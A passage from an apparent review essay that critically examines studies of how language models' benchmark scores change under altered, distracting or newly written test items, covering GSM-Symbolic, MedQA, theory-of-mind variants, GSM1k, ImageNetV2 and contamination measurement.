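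All the models lost accuracy. Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% on GSM-Symbolic to 18.0%, GPT-4o from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview, which did best, from 92.7% to 77.4%. The headline figure, a drop of up to 65%, seems to come from comparing Phi-3-mini's 18.0% with its 83.7% on the full GSM8K test set. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, for example by multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount.

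Their other two printed examples differ in how clearly the clause is irrelevant. One asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated food and answered $39, which is reasonable if the donation is read as a condition of the question. The other example gives the current prices of school supplies, which total $291, and asks what Liam should pay now, assuming that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. That would have been last year's bill, so the answer is hard to defend on any reading.

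GSM-Symbolic also reports an experiment that suggests ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. The prompt included eight solved GSM-NoOp problems whose solutions ignored the extra clause. Although these examples showed which reading was intended, Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Both are small models, so the result may not hold for GPT-4o or the o1 models.

Adding obviously irrelevant sentences lowers scores much less. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences from other GSM8K problems, so that a question about ruined castles, for example, also mentioned paintball guns. In a second condition, they inserted general facts without numbers. The table compares the drops from one inserted sentence with those on GSM-NoOp, in percentage points, for four models that appear in both studies.

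| Model | Clause that looks relevant (GSM-NoOp) | Unrelated sentence with a number | Unrelated sentence without a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 56.8 | 9.9 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 56.0 | 8.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruct | 24.4 | 16.1 | 8.1 |

The studies used different prompts and settings, but the gap for the first three models is too wide for those differences to matter much. Most of the drop in scores comes from how relevant the added text looks. Stray numbers also mislead the small models, and the effect grows with the number of added sentences. When the added sentences outnumbered the original ones two to one, Gemma 2 9B fell from 81.3% to 32.1%, while OpenAI's o3 fell only from 97.4% to 93.9%.

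Some of these insertions may have changed the question by accident. Sun and colleagues picked the numeric sentences at random, and one like "He then sells half of them" would seem to be about the person in the original problem. Some correct answers may also have been scored as wrong. In the castle problem, o3 found the right answer, 44, then worked out a payment plan and counted the paintball guns. A scorer that reads the last number would mark that reply wrong.

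### An audit of the distracting clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't release GSM-NoOp, so the March 2026 re-run on newer models needed its own version. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, guided by the three published examples, and 945 of the clauses were usable. Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each labelled every clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. The main analysis kept only the 117 that GPT-5.5 labelled truly irrelevant.

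For example, in a problem about a later total, it kept a clause saying that Luis took three days of unpaid leave in February. It rejected a clause saying that a review downgraded three of Qasim's baskets from three points to two, because that could well change his score.

Before the audit, the drops were about as large as those of 2024. On the 117 audited questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero. The original study had also tested GPT-4o, and the re-run used the version current at that time, so improvements to the model can't explain why its drop disappeared, but the choice of clauses can. According to the re-run, the models had made the sensible guess that a fact mentioned in a word problem probably matters.

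The two auditors agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32. This statistic corrects the share of cases in which two judges agree for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses and Opus kept 36%. If 0.32 refers to a simple keep-or-reject choice, they agreed on about 73% of the clauses, compared with 61% expected by chance. But judges whose acceptance rates differ this much can't reach a kappa above about 0.4. By the same calculation, Opus would have kept nearly nine in ten of GPT-5.5's 117 clauses, so the two disagreed mainly about how strict to be. The drops were also indistinguishable from zero on the roughly 340 clauses kept by Opus, the more lenient auditor.

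A set of 117 questions can't rule out a small drop. If a model's result changes on 5% of them, the standard error of the drop is about two points, so a measured drop of one point is compatible with a true drop of five.

The selection of clauses is a bigger problem. An auditor and a model taking the test both have to decide whether a clause affects the answer, so if a clause tends to mislead language models, GPT-5.5 is likely to call it ambiguous and remove it. That leaves the distractors that are easy to ignore. For example, the audit rejected a clause about last month's sale price, although it concerns an earlier period just as Luis's leave does. The re-run had no human solvers to show which rejected clauses really had two readings. It would also help to know whether the models' wrong answers were the ones that follow from the alternative readings.

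The re-run is good evidence that a large drop on clauses of this style doesn't mean a model can't reason. It is weaker evidence that current models can ignore any irrelevant clause, because it removed most of the difficult cases without showing that they were unfair.

### "None of the other answers"

Researchers can change the options in a multiple-choice test without changing the question. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". The researchers expected a model that reasons to score the same, because the questions still required the same clinical reasoning. A clinician checked the edited questions, and 68 went into the test. The other 32 were apparently dropped because the new option wasn't clearly correct.

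DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% on these 68 questions, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, though the article's text and table differ on which model lost how much. The confidence intervals are wide, and the one for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 3 to 19 points. The endpoints are all multiples of 1/74, which suggests that the intervals were computed from 74 questions instead of 68. The larger drops are still much bigger than chance would explain.

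The edited question requires a different kind of judgement. In the original, someone with only a rough idea of the case can compare the options and choose the best, or recognise the right one on sight. In the example that Bedi and colleagues print, the right answer is "Reassurance". Once that option is gone, the solver has to rule out each of the others, which means judging whether a treatment is wrong instead of whether it is worse than another. Medical exams often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and one of the remaining options is always the best of those listed, but a model that chose it every time would score zero.

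Bedi and colleagues infer that a model with such a drop would be unreliable in clinics, where novel presentations are common. But the edited questions describe the same patients as before and change only the answer options, which real cases don't have. The drop does show that a MedQA score depends heavily on the options, so the score is a poor guide to how a model would do without them.

The study had no human participants, so it can't show how many points doctors would lose. Asking the models the original questions without options would also be useful. If a model suggests reassurance without seeing any options, but doesn't choose "none" when reassurance is missing from the list, it has the medical knowledge and the format is causing the error. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops. That fits the idea that the new format requires checking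 every option in turn, but it also fits Bedi and colleagues' view that the other models rely more on familiar patterns.

### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

A small edit can also reverse the correct answer. In 2023, Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-old children on tests of theory of mind, the ability to track what other people believe and want. In one test story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", giving that word a 99% probability.

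In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the story so that the label would no longer fool Sam. In one version the bag was transparent, in another a trusted friend had told her what was in it, and in a third she had filled the bag and written the label herself. GPT-3.5 still assigned probabilities of 95%, 97% and 87% to "chocolate". In a second story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to Mark thinking the cat was in the basket, even though he had moved it.

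Some of these failures are hard to excuse, but several variants demand more than the original did. With the transparent bag, the solver has to work out that Sam can see the popcorn and that what she sees outweighs the label. In another variant, the cat sits on the containers instead of in them, so John would see it as soon as he looked around. Ullman acknowledges that a failure there may reflect poor understanding of the scene or of spatial relations, which a theory-of-mind test isn't meant to measure. In a third variant, Sam can neither see into the bag nor read, so she has no reason to believe that it holds either food, and comparing the probabilities for "popcorn" and "chocolate" can't show whether the model is right.

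The results also depended on details of the prompt. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 correctly favoured popcorn, by 58% to 36%, when completing a sentence about what Sam loves eating. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported the opposite, apparently because of an accidental double space in the prompt. If an extra space can reverse the answer, one prompt per story is weak evidence.

Ullman argues that a few such failures should count for more than many successes. He writes that if a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 but fails at 213 × 261, it hasn't learned a general method for multiplying. His argument is persuasive when the failed question requires only the skill being tested. But multiplying three-digit numbers takes more steps, and a person who knows the method could easily get the answer wrong without paper.

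In a reply to Ullman, *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) rewrote the stories to state the inferences that people usually make. Scores improved significantly, and the study concludes that failing such a task may not mean that a model lacks theory of mind. For the transparent bag, the extra statement could be that Sam sees what is inside. That removes an auxiliary demand, but it also supplies much of the reasoning, so the improvement doesn't show that the model could have made the inference unaided.

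GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its scores are of historical interest. The overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the later GPT-4 reached human level on false-belief tasks, perhaps helped by memorised test stories, but sometimes failed reworded versions.

### Questions with a missing fact

GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, includes "critical thinking" problems, which lack a fact needed for the solution. In one, a shirt takes two bolts of blue fibre and some white fibre, and the model is asked for the total. The right response is that the amount of white fibre is missing. Paul, Karim and colleagues (2026) translated the set into Bangla in *GSM-Plus-BN* and tested six open-weight models. On the critical-thinking problems, the models scored between 6.6% and 31.8% with a plain prompt, and between 11.0% and 33.0% when asked to reason step by step. The best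 score on paraphrased problems was 91.8%. Paul and colleagues conclude that current models fundamentally lack complex, multi-step reasoning.

These items are a poor test of multi-step reasoning because they have no solution. The model has to detect that something is missing and report it, but the step-by-step prompt described the model as a skilled solver of word problems and called for a solution with equations. A model could detect the gap and still assume a value because the prompt required an answer.

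It is also unclear what the scores measure. Paul and colleagues used exact matching and state that every variant keeps the original problem's numerical answer, which can't be right for a problem with a missing fact. If the answer key contained the original number, a model would be marked correct for guessing the missing amount and incorrect for pointing out that it was missing. If the key contained a phrase instead, exact matching would reject many correct replies. Another result also suggests trouble with the scoring. With the plain prompt, Qwen3 32B scored 14.0% on the original problems but 47.5% on their paraphrases, which is much easier to explain by answers that couldn't be read during scoring than by weak reasoning.

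Sun and colleagues removed the final question from GSM8K problems and kept the facts. The 13 models they tested still gave the original answer in 20% to 37% of cases, often with the same reasoning as before, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. But a reader can often guess the missing question from the facts. Without its last sentence, Sophie's problem still gives three counts, a total and a tube with an unknown number of balls, so the obvious question is how many balls are in the tube. Deleting the question from newly written problems would show how often a model can guess it without having seen the original.

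A fairer test would mix complete and incomplete problems and warn the solver that some might be missing a fact. It would credit any reply that names the missing quantity. It would also count false alarms on the complete problems, since a model that always objected would get full marks on the incomplete ones.

### How to audit the variants

A validity audit checks whether the answer key still holds after an edit and how much harder the edit makes the question for people. Several people first solve each variant without seeing the original, the key or one another's answers. Nobody should ask them about the added clause until they have finished, because asking whether it is irrelevant draws attention to it. If they all count 190 kiwis, the key is probably sound. If some answer 185, the auditor asks why. A solver who says "I forgot that small kiwis count" has made a mistake, but one who can defend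 185 has found a second reading of the question.

The auditor should remove items because another answer is defensible, not just because many people got them wrong. Otherwise the audit also discards items whose distractors are difficult but fair. Reporting the models' scores on the removed items as well lets readers see how much the result depends on removing them.

Agreement statistics such as kappa show whether other judges would have kept the same items. They require at least two judges, so Bedi and colleagues, who used only one clinician, couldn't report any. A low kappa needs a breakdown of the disagreements, because two judges who differ only in strictness pose less of a problem than two who keep entirely different items.

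Even if the answer key is correct, a variant may be harder for everyone, so the audit needs a human control like the one that Gardner and colleagues ran. A new group of people takes the test, and each person sees only one version of each item, either the original or the variant. Suppose an added clause lowers people's accuracy from 95% to 85% and a model's from 95% to 60%. In log-odds, people drop by 1.2 and the model by 2.5, so about half of the model's drop matches the drop in people. The comparison depends on who takes the test. For GSM8K they might be schoolchildren, but for MedQA they would have to be doctors or medical students.

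Publishing the items lets others repeat the audit. GSM-NoOp's items were still unavailable at the time of the re-run, so outsiders couldn't count how many of its clauses were like the small kiwis and how many were like the donated loaves. But later models could train on published items, which is why Ullman offered no generator for his variations. Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing a representative part and holding back the rest.

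## Newly written test items: memorised answers or a harder test

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which inflates their scores on the original items. Newly written items can show how large this inflation is, but only if they are as hard as the originals.

### How memorised answers inflate a score

Suppose a model solves 60% of the items it has never seen and has memorised the answers to a random 30% of a test. It gets all the memorised items right, and 60% of the rest:

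0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 60% = 72%

The model scores 60% on newly written items of the same difficulty, 12 points lower than on the original test. It would also have scored 60% on the original test if the answers had never leaked, so the whole drop comes from inflation of the first score.

If m is the share of the test that a model has memorised and p is its success rate on unseen items, then

original score = m + (1 − m)p

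drop = m(1 − p)

The drop in score due to memorisation shrinks as ability rises, because a strong model would have solved most of the memorised items anyway. If 30% of the original test was memorised, a model that solves 20% of unseen items drops 24 points on new items, while one that solves 95% drops only 1.5. On the item response curve, by contrast, a fixed increase in difficulty lowers scores most in the middle of the ability range and little at the bottom.

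Dividing the drop by 1 − p gives an estimate of the memorised share, here 12/40 = 30%. This assumes that the model answers every memorised item correctly and that these items are a random sample of the test. If the model mostly memorised easy items that it could have solved anyway, the estimate will be too low.

Memorisation can also lower a model's score on variants that closely copy the originals, because the model may repeat the old answer after the numbers have changed. If the model in the example did this on half of the items it had memorised, it would score 51% on the variants, a drop of 21 points. Twelve of those points would come from inflation of the original score, and the other nine from new errors caused by memorisation. Newly written items with different stories avoid this problem, but researchers have to check how hard they are before using them as a difficulty-matched control.

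### A second set of school arithmetic problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems meant to match GSM8K. The writers were not allowed to use language models. Each saw three GSM8K problems of similar estimated difficulty, measured in solution steps, and wrote one with the requested number of steps about a new situation. In one of the results, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, so at what price should Lee sell each share? (The answer is $44.)

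A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This and other reviews reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The researchers then removed another 170 so that the remaining answers matched GSM8K's in size, since larger numbers alone can lower a model's score.

Three checks compared the new problems with those in GSM8K, two of them using people who hadn't written any of the problems. In the first, nineteen people tried to pick out one new problem mixed with four from GSM8K. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, not significantly more than the 20% expected from guessing. In the second, fourteen others solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones under a time limit. The third used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have learned from GSM8K because their training data predates it.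 Their scores on the two sets were nearly the same, but models that weak presumably solve so few word problems that a harder set would hardly have lowered their scores.

The tested models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest drop on the new problems was 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's lost accuracy at nearly every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families did so to a lesser extent. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models lost almost no accuracy. Some Claude models did better on GSM1k, which fits the suggestion from human solvers that GSM1k is slightly easier. Each set has more than 1,200 questions, so the standard error of a drop is about 1.6 points for a model near 80% accuracy, and a drop of 8 points is well beyond chance. Most drops on GSM-Symbolic are uncertain because it was built from only 100 original questions.

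Phi-2's score fell by about 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. If exact recall caused the whole drop, Phi-2 had memorised about one item in eight. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models can reason, though less well than their benchmark scores suggest. Phi-2's score fell at least twice as much on GSM-Symbolic, which fits Długosz and colleagues' explanation that arithmetic errors were the main cause of that drop.

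Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations for the small drops of the strongest models. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test. The researchers favour the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. But a model that solves 95% of unseen problems can lose at most five points even if it has memorised every answer. So although the small drops are good evidence that these models can do school arithmetic, we can infer almost nothing from them about whether GSM8K was in the training data.

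To look for memorisation more directly, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test problems. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data. The measure is the average log-probability per character:

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here c is the number of characters and xᵢ is the i-th piece of the text. Models with a higher value tended to have larger drops (rank correlation 0.36, p = 0.03). The study's abstract reports 0.36 as the squared correlation, but the analysis gives it as the correlation itself, which makes the link rather weak.

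Several models don't fit this pattern at all. Mixtral-8x22b had the lowest value and its instruction-tuned version the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts. The Llemma models had high values and hardly any drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training data. Math-Shepherd, a model tuned on mathematics, had one of the largest drops and a fairly low value. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training revealed correct reasoning for GSM8K problems without including the problems themselves. They also suggest that developers may have trained on similar data or picked the version of a model that did best on GSM8K. Either practice can raise the GSM8K score without any memorised answers.

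The measure also combines memory with general fluency, because a model trained on many word problems will assign higher probability to new ones too. Subtracting the same average for the GSM1k problems would remove much of this effect.

### When matching makes the new test harder

An older replication in computer vision shows that a carefully built new test set can still fail to match the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, ImageNetV2.

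The researchers had tried to rule out harder photographs as the cause. Crowdworkers saw a grid of photographs with a label such as "goldfish" and selected those that showed one. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it, and models do much better on photographs with a high frequency. The researchers matched the new set's distribution of frequencies to the old one's. For example, if 40% of ImageNet's goldfish photographs had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones had to fall in that range.

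*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that this procedure favours harder photographs. About ten workers judged each photograph, so the measured frequency was a noisy estimate of the true frequency across all possible workers. The noise pushes estimates up as often as down, but ImageNet's photographs had already passed a filter for clear images, while the new candidates, which came from the photo site Flickr, had not.

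As an invented example, suppose every photograph is either clear, so that 90% of workers would select it, or doubtful, so that 60% would. Suppose also that clear photographs make up 80% of ImageNet and 20% of the Flickr candidates. The procedure matches photographs that exactly eight of ten workers selected, which happens for 19.4% of clear photographs and 12.1% of doubtful ones.

| | ImageNet | Flickr candidates |
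|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs that eight of ten selected (share of all) | 15.5% | 3.9% |
| Doubtful photographs that eight of ten selected (share of all) | 2.4% | 9.7% |
| Share of clear photographs among the matched ones | 86.5% | 28.6% |
| Average true selection frequency of the matched ones | 86% | 69% |

The Flickr photographs in the match tend to be harder than the ImageNet ones, even though both groups have a measured frequency of 80%. Most of the Flickr photographs are doubtful ones that generous workers happened to rate, while most of the ImageNet photographs are clear ones that strict workers happened to rate. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. These coins have the same results as two-headed coins, and the only way to distinguish them is to flip them again.

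More workers reduce the bias but never remove it. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues describe the true frequencies with two beta distributions, Beta(α + 1, β) for ImageNet and Beta(α, β) for Flickr. With n workers per photograph, the true frequencies of the matched set follow the mixture

[n / (n + α + β)] × ImageNet + [(α + β) / (n + α + β)] × Flickr

If α and β are both 2, using ten workers produces a set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the unfiltered candidates. Using forty workers raises the ImageNet share to 91%.

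Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each photograph, with ImageNet and ImageNetV2 photographs mixed in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. The original measurements had been 71% and 73%, so the new set went from two points ahead to 4.5 points behind. Both figures rose, perhaps because the second study screened its workers, but this shouldn't affect the comparison because the workers didn't know which photographs were new. The original data also show signs of the bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per photograph instead of ten, the drop in the models' accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

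To estimate the drop without the bias, they calculated how accurate the models would have been if the new photographs had the same true frequencies as the old ones. Reweighting the photographs by the new measurements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty judgements are still noisy, so some of the bias remains in this figure. The jackknife, a standard correction that estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, lowered it to 4.6. Modelling the noise directly gave 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. By that estimate, harder photographs account for about 8 of the original 11.7 points.

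The remaining 3.6 points could include some overfitting to the old test set, but Engstrom and colleagues mention other possibilities. Some workers select more photographs than others regardless of the label, which adds noise that the model does not account for. Standards may also have changed over the years. If so, ImageNet's photographs had met the standards of both periods, while the new ones had met only the later standard.

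The remedy is to select the items with one set of measurements and check their difficulty with another, from different people. GSM1k is less exposed to this problem than ImageNetV2 because its last selection step used the size of the answers, which involves no measurement noise, and people who had played no part in the selection checked its difficulty. Its estimates of solution steps are rough, but the human checks would have caught a large difference in difficulty.

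### Signs of memory without a matched test

Some failures suggest memorisation even without a difficulty-matched control. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three programs that control robot arms, including Pi0.5, which ATOM-Bench also tested. The standard benchmark, LIBERO, uses the same tasks that the programs train on, with the objects in almost the same places, so by design it tests memorisation. The programs succeeded more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, but almost never when the researchers moved the objects or changed the task. However, Pi0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects, where the other two programs fell to zero.

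Success rates alone can't show how much harder the new positions are, but Zhou and colleagues also watched what the robots did. When a robot was told to put the salad dressing in the basket, it reached for a can of alphabet soup that stood in the bottle's place. When the bottle was removed and nothing replaced it, the robot closed its gripper on empty air in the same spot. Greater difficulty can't explain these movements, which look like a replay of the training demonstrations. The robot also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. This is weaker evidence, because no response to such an instruction is clearly right, but it suggests that the instruction had little effect on the movement.

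The same experiment is a reason to doubt that a small drop shows robustness. The programs' performance was fairly stable when the researchers rephrased the instructions, but rephrasing won't affect a program that doesn't use its instructions. Zhou and colleagues therefore call this robustness illusory.

A common method measures how much performance drops as a question's wording moves further from the original, on the assumption that memorised answers survive only small changes, whereas a learned skill degrades gradually. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) applied this method to eight programming models and 19 benchmarks. They paraphrased the instructions, or replaced variable names with random ones, in five steps of increasing strength. A model's sensitivity on an item is its largest drop in performance between one step and the next. They treated this as a measure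 of "memorization advantage", the gap between performance on seen and unseen data, although they didn't compare the benchmarks with new items of matched difficulty.

Djiré and colleagues list two of the benchmarks, APPS and CodeContest, among StarCoder's training data. StarCoder's sensitivity was about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, far higher than that of the other models, but it had no comparable peak on CodeContest. Known exposure therefore came with high sensitivity in only one of the two cases.

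Sensitivity was surprisingly low on two benchmarks that researchers have long suspected of leaking into training data. It was between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J, a set of real bugs to repair, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a set of security flaws. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the underlying patterns, or that they may have seen the items so often that they recognise them even after small changes. A third possibility on CVEFixes is that a model gave every program the same verdict, which would also produce a sensitivity near zero.

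High sensitivity is ambiguous too. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that it can come from gaps in a model's knowledge instead of memorisation, as one would expect on items the model only half-solves. The measure is also biased upward, because the largest of several noisy differences tends to be above zero even if the changes have no effect.

### What a matched control can settle

Testing the same model on the original items, the variants and a set of new items matched for difficulty can distinguish an inflated original score from trouble with the variants. The figures in this table are invented and do not account for chance.

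| Original items (%) | Variants (%) | New matched items (%) | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 60 | 60 | The original score was inflated by 12 points, and the variants cost nothing |
| 60 | 51 | 60 | The original score was sound, and the variants are harder or the model is sensitive to the change |
| 72 | 51 | 60 | The original score was inflated by 12 points, and the variants cost another nine |
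| 85 | 85 | 85 | There is no sign of inflation specific to the original items |

The control can't show why an original score was inflated, because memorised answers, leaked chains of reasoning and choosing the model version that did best on the test all produce the pattern in the first row. It also doesn't show whether the variants in the second row are harder for everyone. Testing that requires a separate human control on the variants.

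A drop of zero, as in the last row, doesn't show that the model is good at word problems in general either. Suppose a model solves 60% of school word problems of every kind, and its developer then trains it on 100,000 new problems in the style of GSM8K. It now solves 85% of GSM8K and 85% of GSM1k, but only 65% of the problems in a textbook that phrases them differently. The model has memorised no test answers, and the drop is zero because the extra practice helps equally on both sets. New items reveal less about this kind of training the more closely they imitate the old ones.

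Whether 85% is then too high depends on what the score is meant to measure. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) use programs to generate puzzles and calculations from more than 10¹⁵ possibilities per task, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the exact item before. They count learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning, which is sensible if the aim is to find out whether a model can solve Sudoku. But a Sudoku with its digits swapped counts as a new item, and anyone can use the public generator to make training data. A high score could therefore reflect heavy practice on a few kinds of puzzle, which is weaker evidence of reasoning in general.

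New items can also inherit flaws from the old test. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) studied tests that ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models do surprisingly well on MNLI, a popular test of this kind, even after all the nouns are deleted. OLMo 3 32B scored 89.3% on the intact items and about 72% without the nouns, so it kept 70% of its accuracy above chance. The models that answer without first reasoning kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models.

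The models may have memorised MNLI and recognised the damaged items, or they may have used shortcuts in it. MNLI's writers often used negation when they needed a contradiction, so "never" still suggests one when "The museum has never opened" is cut to "The has never opened". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public collection of training text for the test items. The models were no more robust on items whose first sentence appeared there than on the others, although the search would have missed reworded copies.

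To separate the two explanations, the researchers built new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the eight tested models could have seen. Two other models wrote the second sentence of each item, 168 in MNLI's style and 148 under instructions to avoid the best-known cues. When nouns were removed, every tested model kept more of its performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the items written to avoid cues (37% to 57%). When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", the order reversed in all seven models tested this way. Shortcuts can explain this pattern, but memory of the test can't, because the models had not seen the items.

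The new items are easier than MNLI, so they aren't a difficulty-matched control for it. The models scored 98% to 100% on the intact MNLI-style items, compared with 67% to 89% on MNLI itself. The more relevant comparison is between the two new styles, whose intact scores were closer, with 93% to 98% on the cue-free items. The styles differ in other ways, such as sentence length, and a single volunteer labelled most of the items. But longer sentences alone wouldn't easily explain why the advantage reverses when the negations disappear.

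A replication of MNLI that copied its style perfectly would copy these shortcuts too, and a model that relied on them would show no drop. Testing whether models can draw the inferences without the cues therefore requires new items in a different style. In this case the models also did well on the intact cue-free items, so they did not need the cues to draw the inferences.

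## Variants that need a longer or different solution

Many structural perturbations are designed to make a problem harder, unlike difficulty-matched controls. Some lengthen the solution. Others change a condition so that the familiar method fails, and the model must then detect that this method no longer applies and carry out a new one.

Suppose the shop gives Sophie a free ring with every six bouncy balls in the tube, and the total of 62 toys includes the free rings. Subtracting 48 from 62 still gives 14, but that now includes two rings, so the correct answer is 12 balls. A model that answers 14 has probably used the original method. If a model sets up the right equation but answers 13, it has accounted for the change and made a mistake in the solution. Both answers lower accuracy equally, but only 14 suggests that the model depends on the familiar form of the question.

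### How extra steps lower a score

Suppose a model carries out each step of a solution correctly with probability q, independently of the other steps, and needs every step to reach the answer. Its chance of solving a problem with k steps is q multiplied by itself k times:

P(k) = qᵏ

If q is 0.98, then

P(4) = 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92

P(8) = 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

This model scores seven points lower when the solution is twice as long. It is as reliable on each step of a long problem as on each step of a short one, so none of the drop is due to fragility.

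When a variant needs a different method, accuracy also depends on whether the model detects the change. If it does so with probability n, and always fails otherwise, its accuracy on the variants is n × qᵏ, where q is the chance of getting each step right and k is the number of steps. Suppose a model solves 92% of four-step originals and 70% of eight-step variants. The extra steps alone would lower its accuracy to 0.92² ≈ 85%, so n = 0.70 / 0.85 ≈ 0.82. The extra steps explain seven points of the 22-point drop, and the undetected changes explain the other 15.

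Mirzadeh and colleagues made two sets of longer questions from GSM-Symbolic. P1 adds one clause to each question, and P2 adds two. In one template, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the answer is $6 + $25 = $31. The P1 version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24. The P2 version also takes 25% off any bill over $10, so the caller pays $18. The table gives accuracy in percent.

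| Model | GSM-Symbolic | P1 (one more clause) | P2 (two more clauses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruct | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy falls faster and faster as the number of steps grows steadily, which fits their view that models match patterns instead of reasoning. Independent errors can't explain an accelerating fall by themselves. If q, the chance of getting each step right, stays at 0.98, each added step lowers accuracy by 2% of its current value, so the loss in points shrinks slightly each time. Gemma 2 27B's losses instead grew, from about eight points with the first added clause to 17 with the second.

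But the number of added clauses doesn't equal the number of added steps, as Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in a footnote. In the phone example, the first extra clause raises the number of operations from four to seven, and the second adds a comparison and a discount. Some steps are also harder than others. The accelerating drop in accuracy doesn't appear in all models either. GPT-4o-mini lost slightly less accuracy with the second clause than with the first, and o1-preview lost none.

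Counts reported by Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that arithmetic errors account for some of the fall in scores, although the researchers consider arithmetic an unlikely explanation. Gemma 2 9B got 98.3% of its equations right on GSM-Symbolic and 97.1% on P2. If a typical solution has four equations in the first set and eight in the second, as in the phone example, the share of solutions without an arithmetic error falls from 93% to 79%. That alone would lower the model's score from 79.1% to about 67%. The model scored 41.8% on P2, so arithmetic explains perhaps a third of the loss.

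They also interpret the wider spread of scores on P2 as a sign that pattern matching has become harder, but scores near 50% vary more by chance than scores near 95%. GPT-4o's standard deviation rose from 1.9 to 3.4 points, close to the rise from 2.2 to 3.2 that the binomial formula predicts for 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini supports their interpretation better, because its standard deviation on P2 was 6.3 points, above the predicted 5.0.

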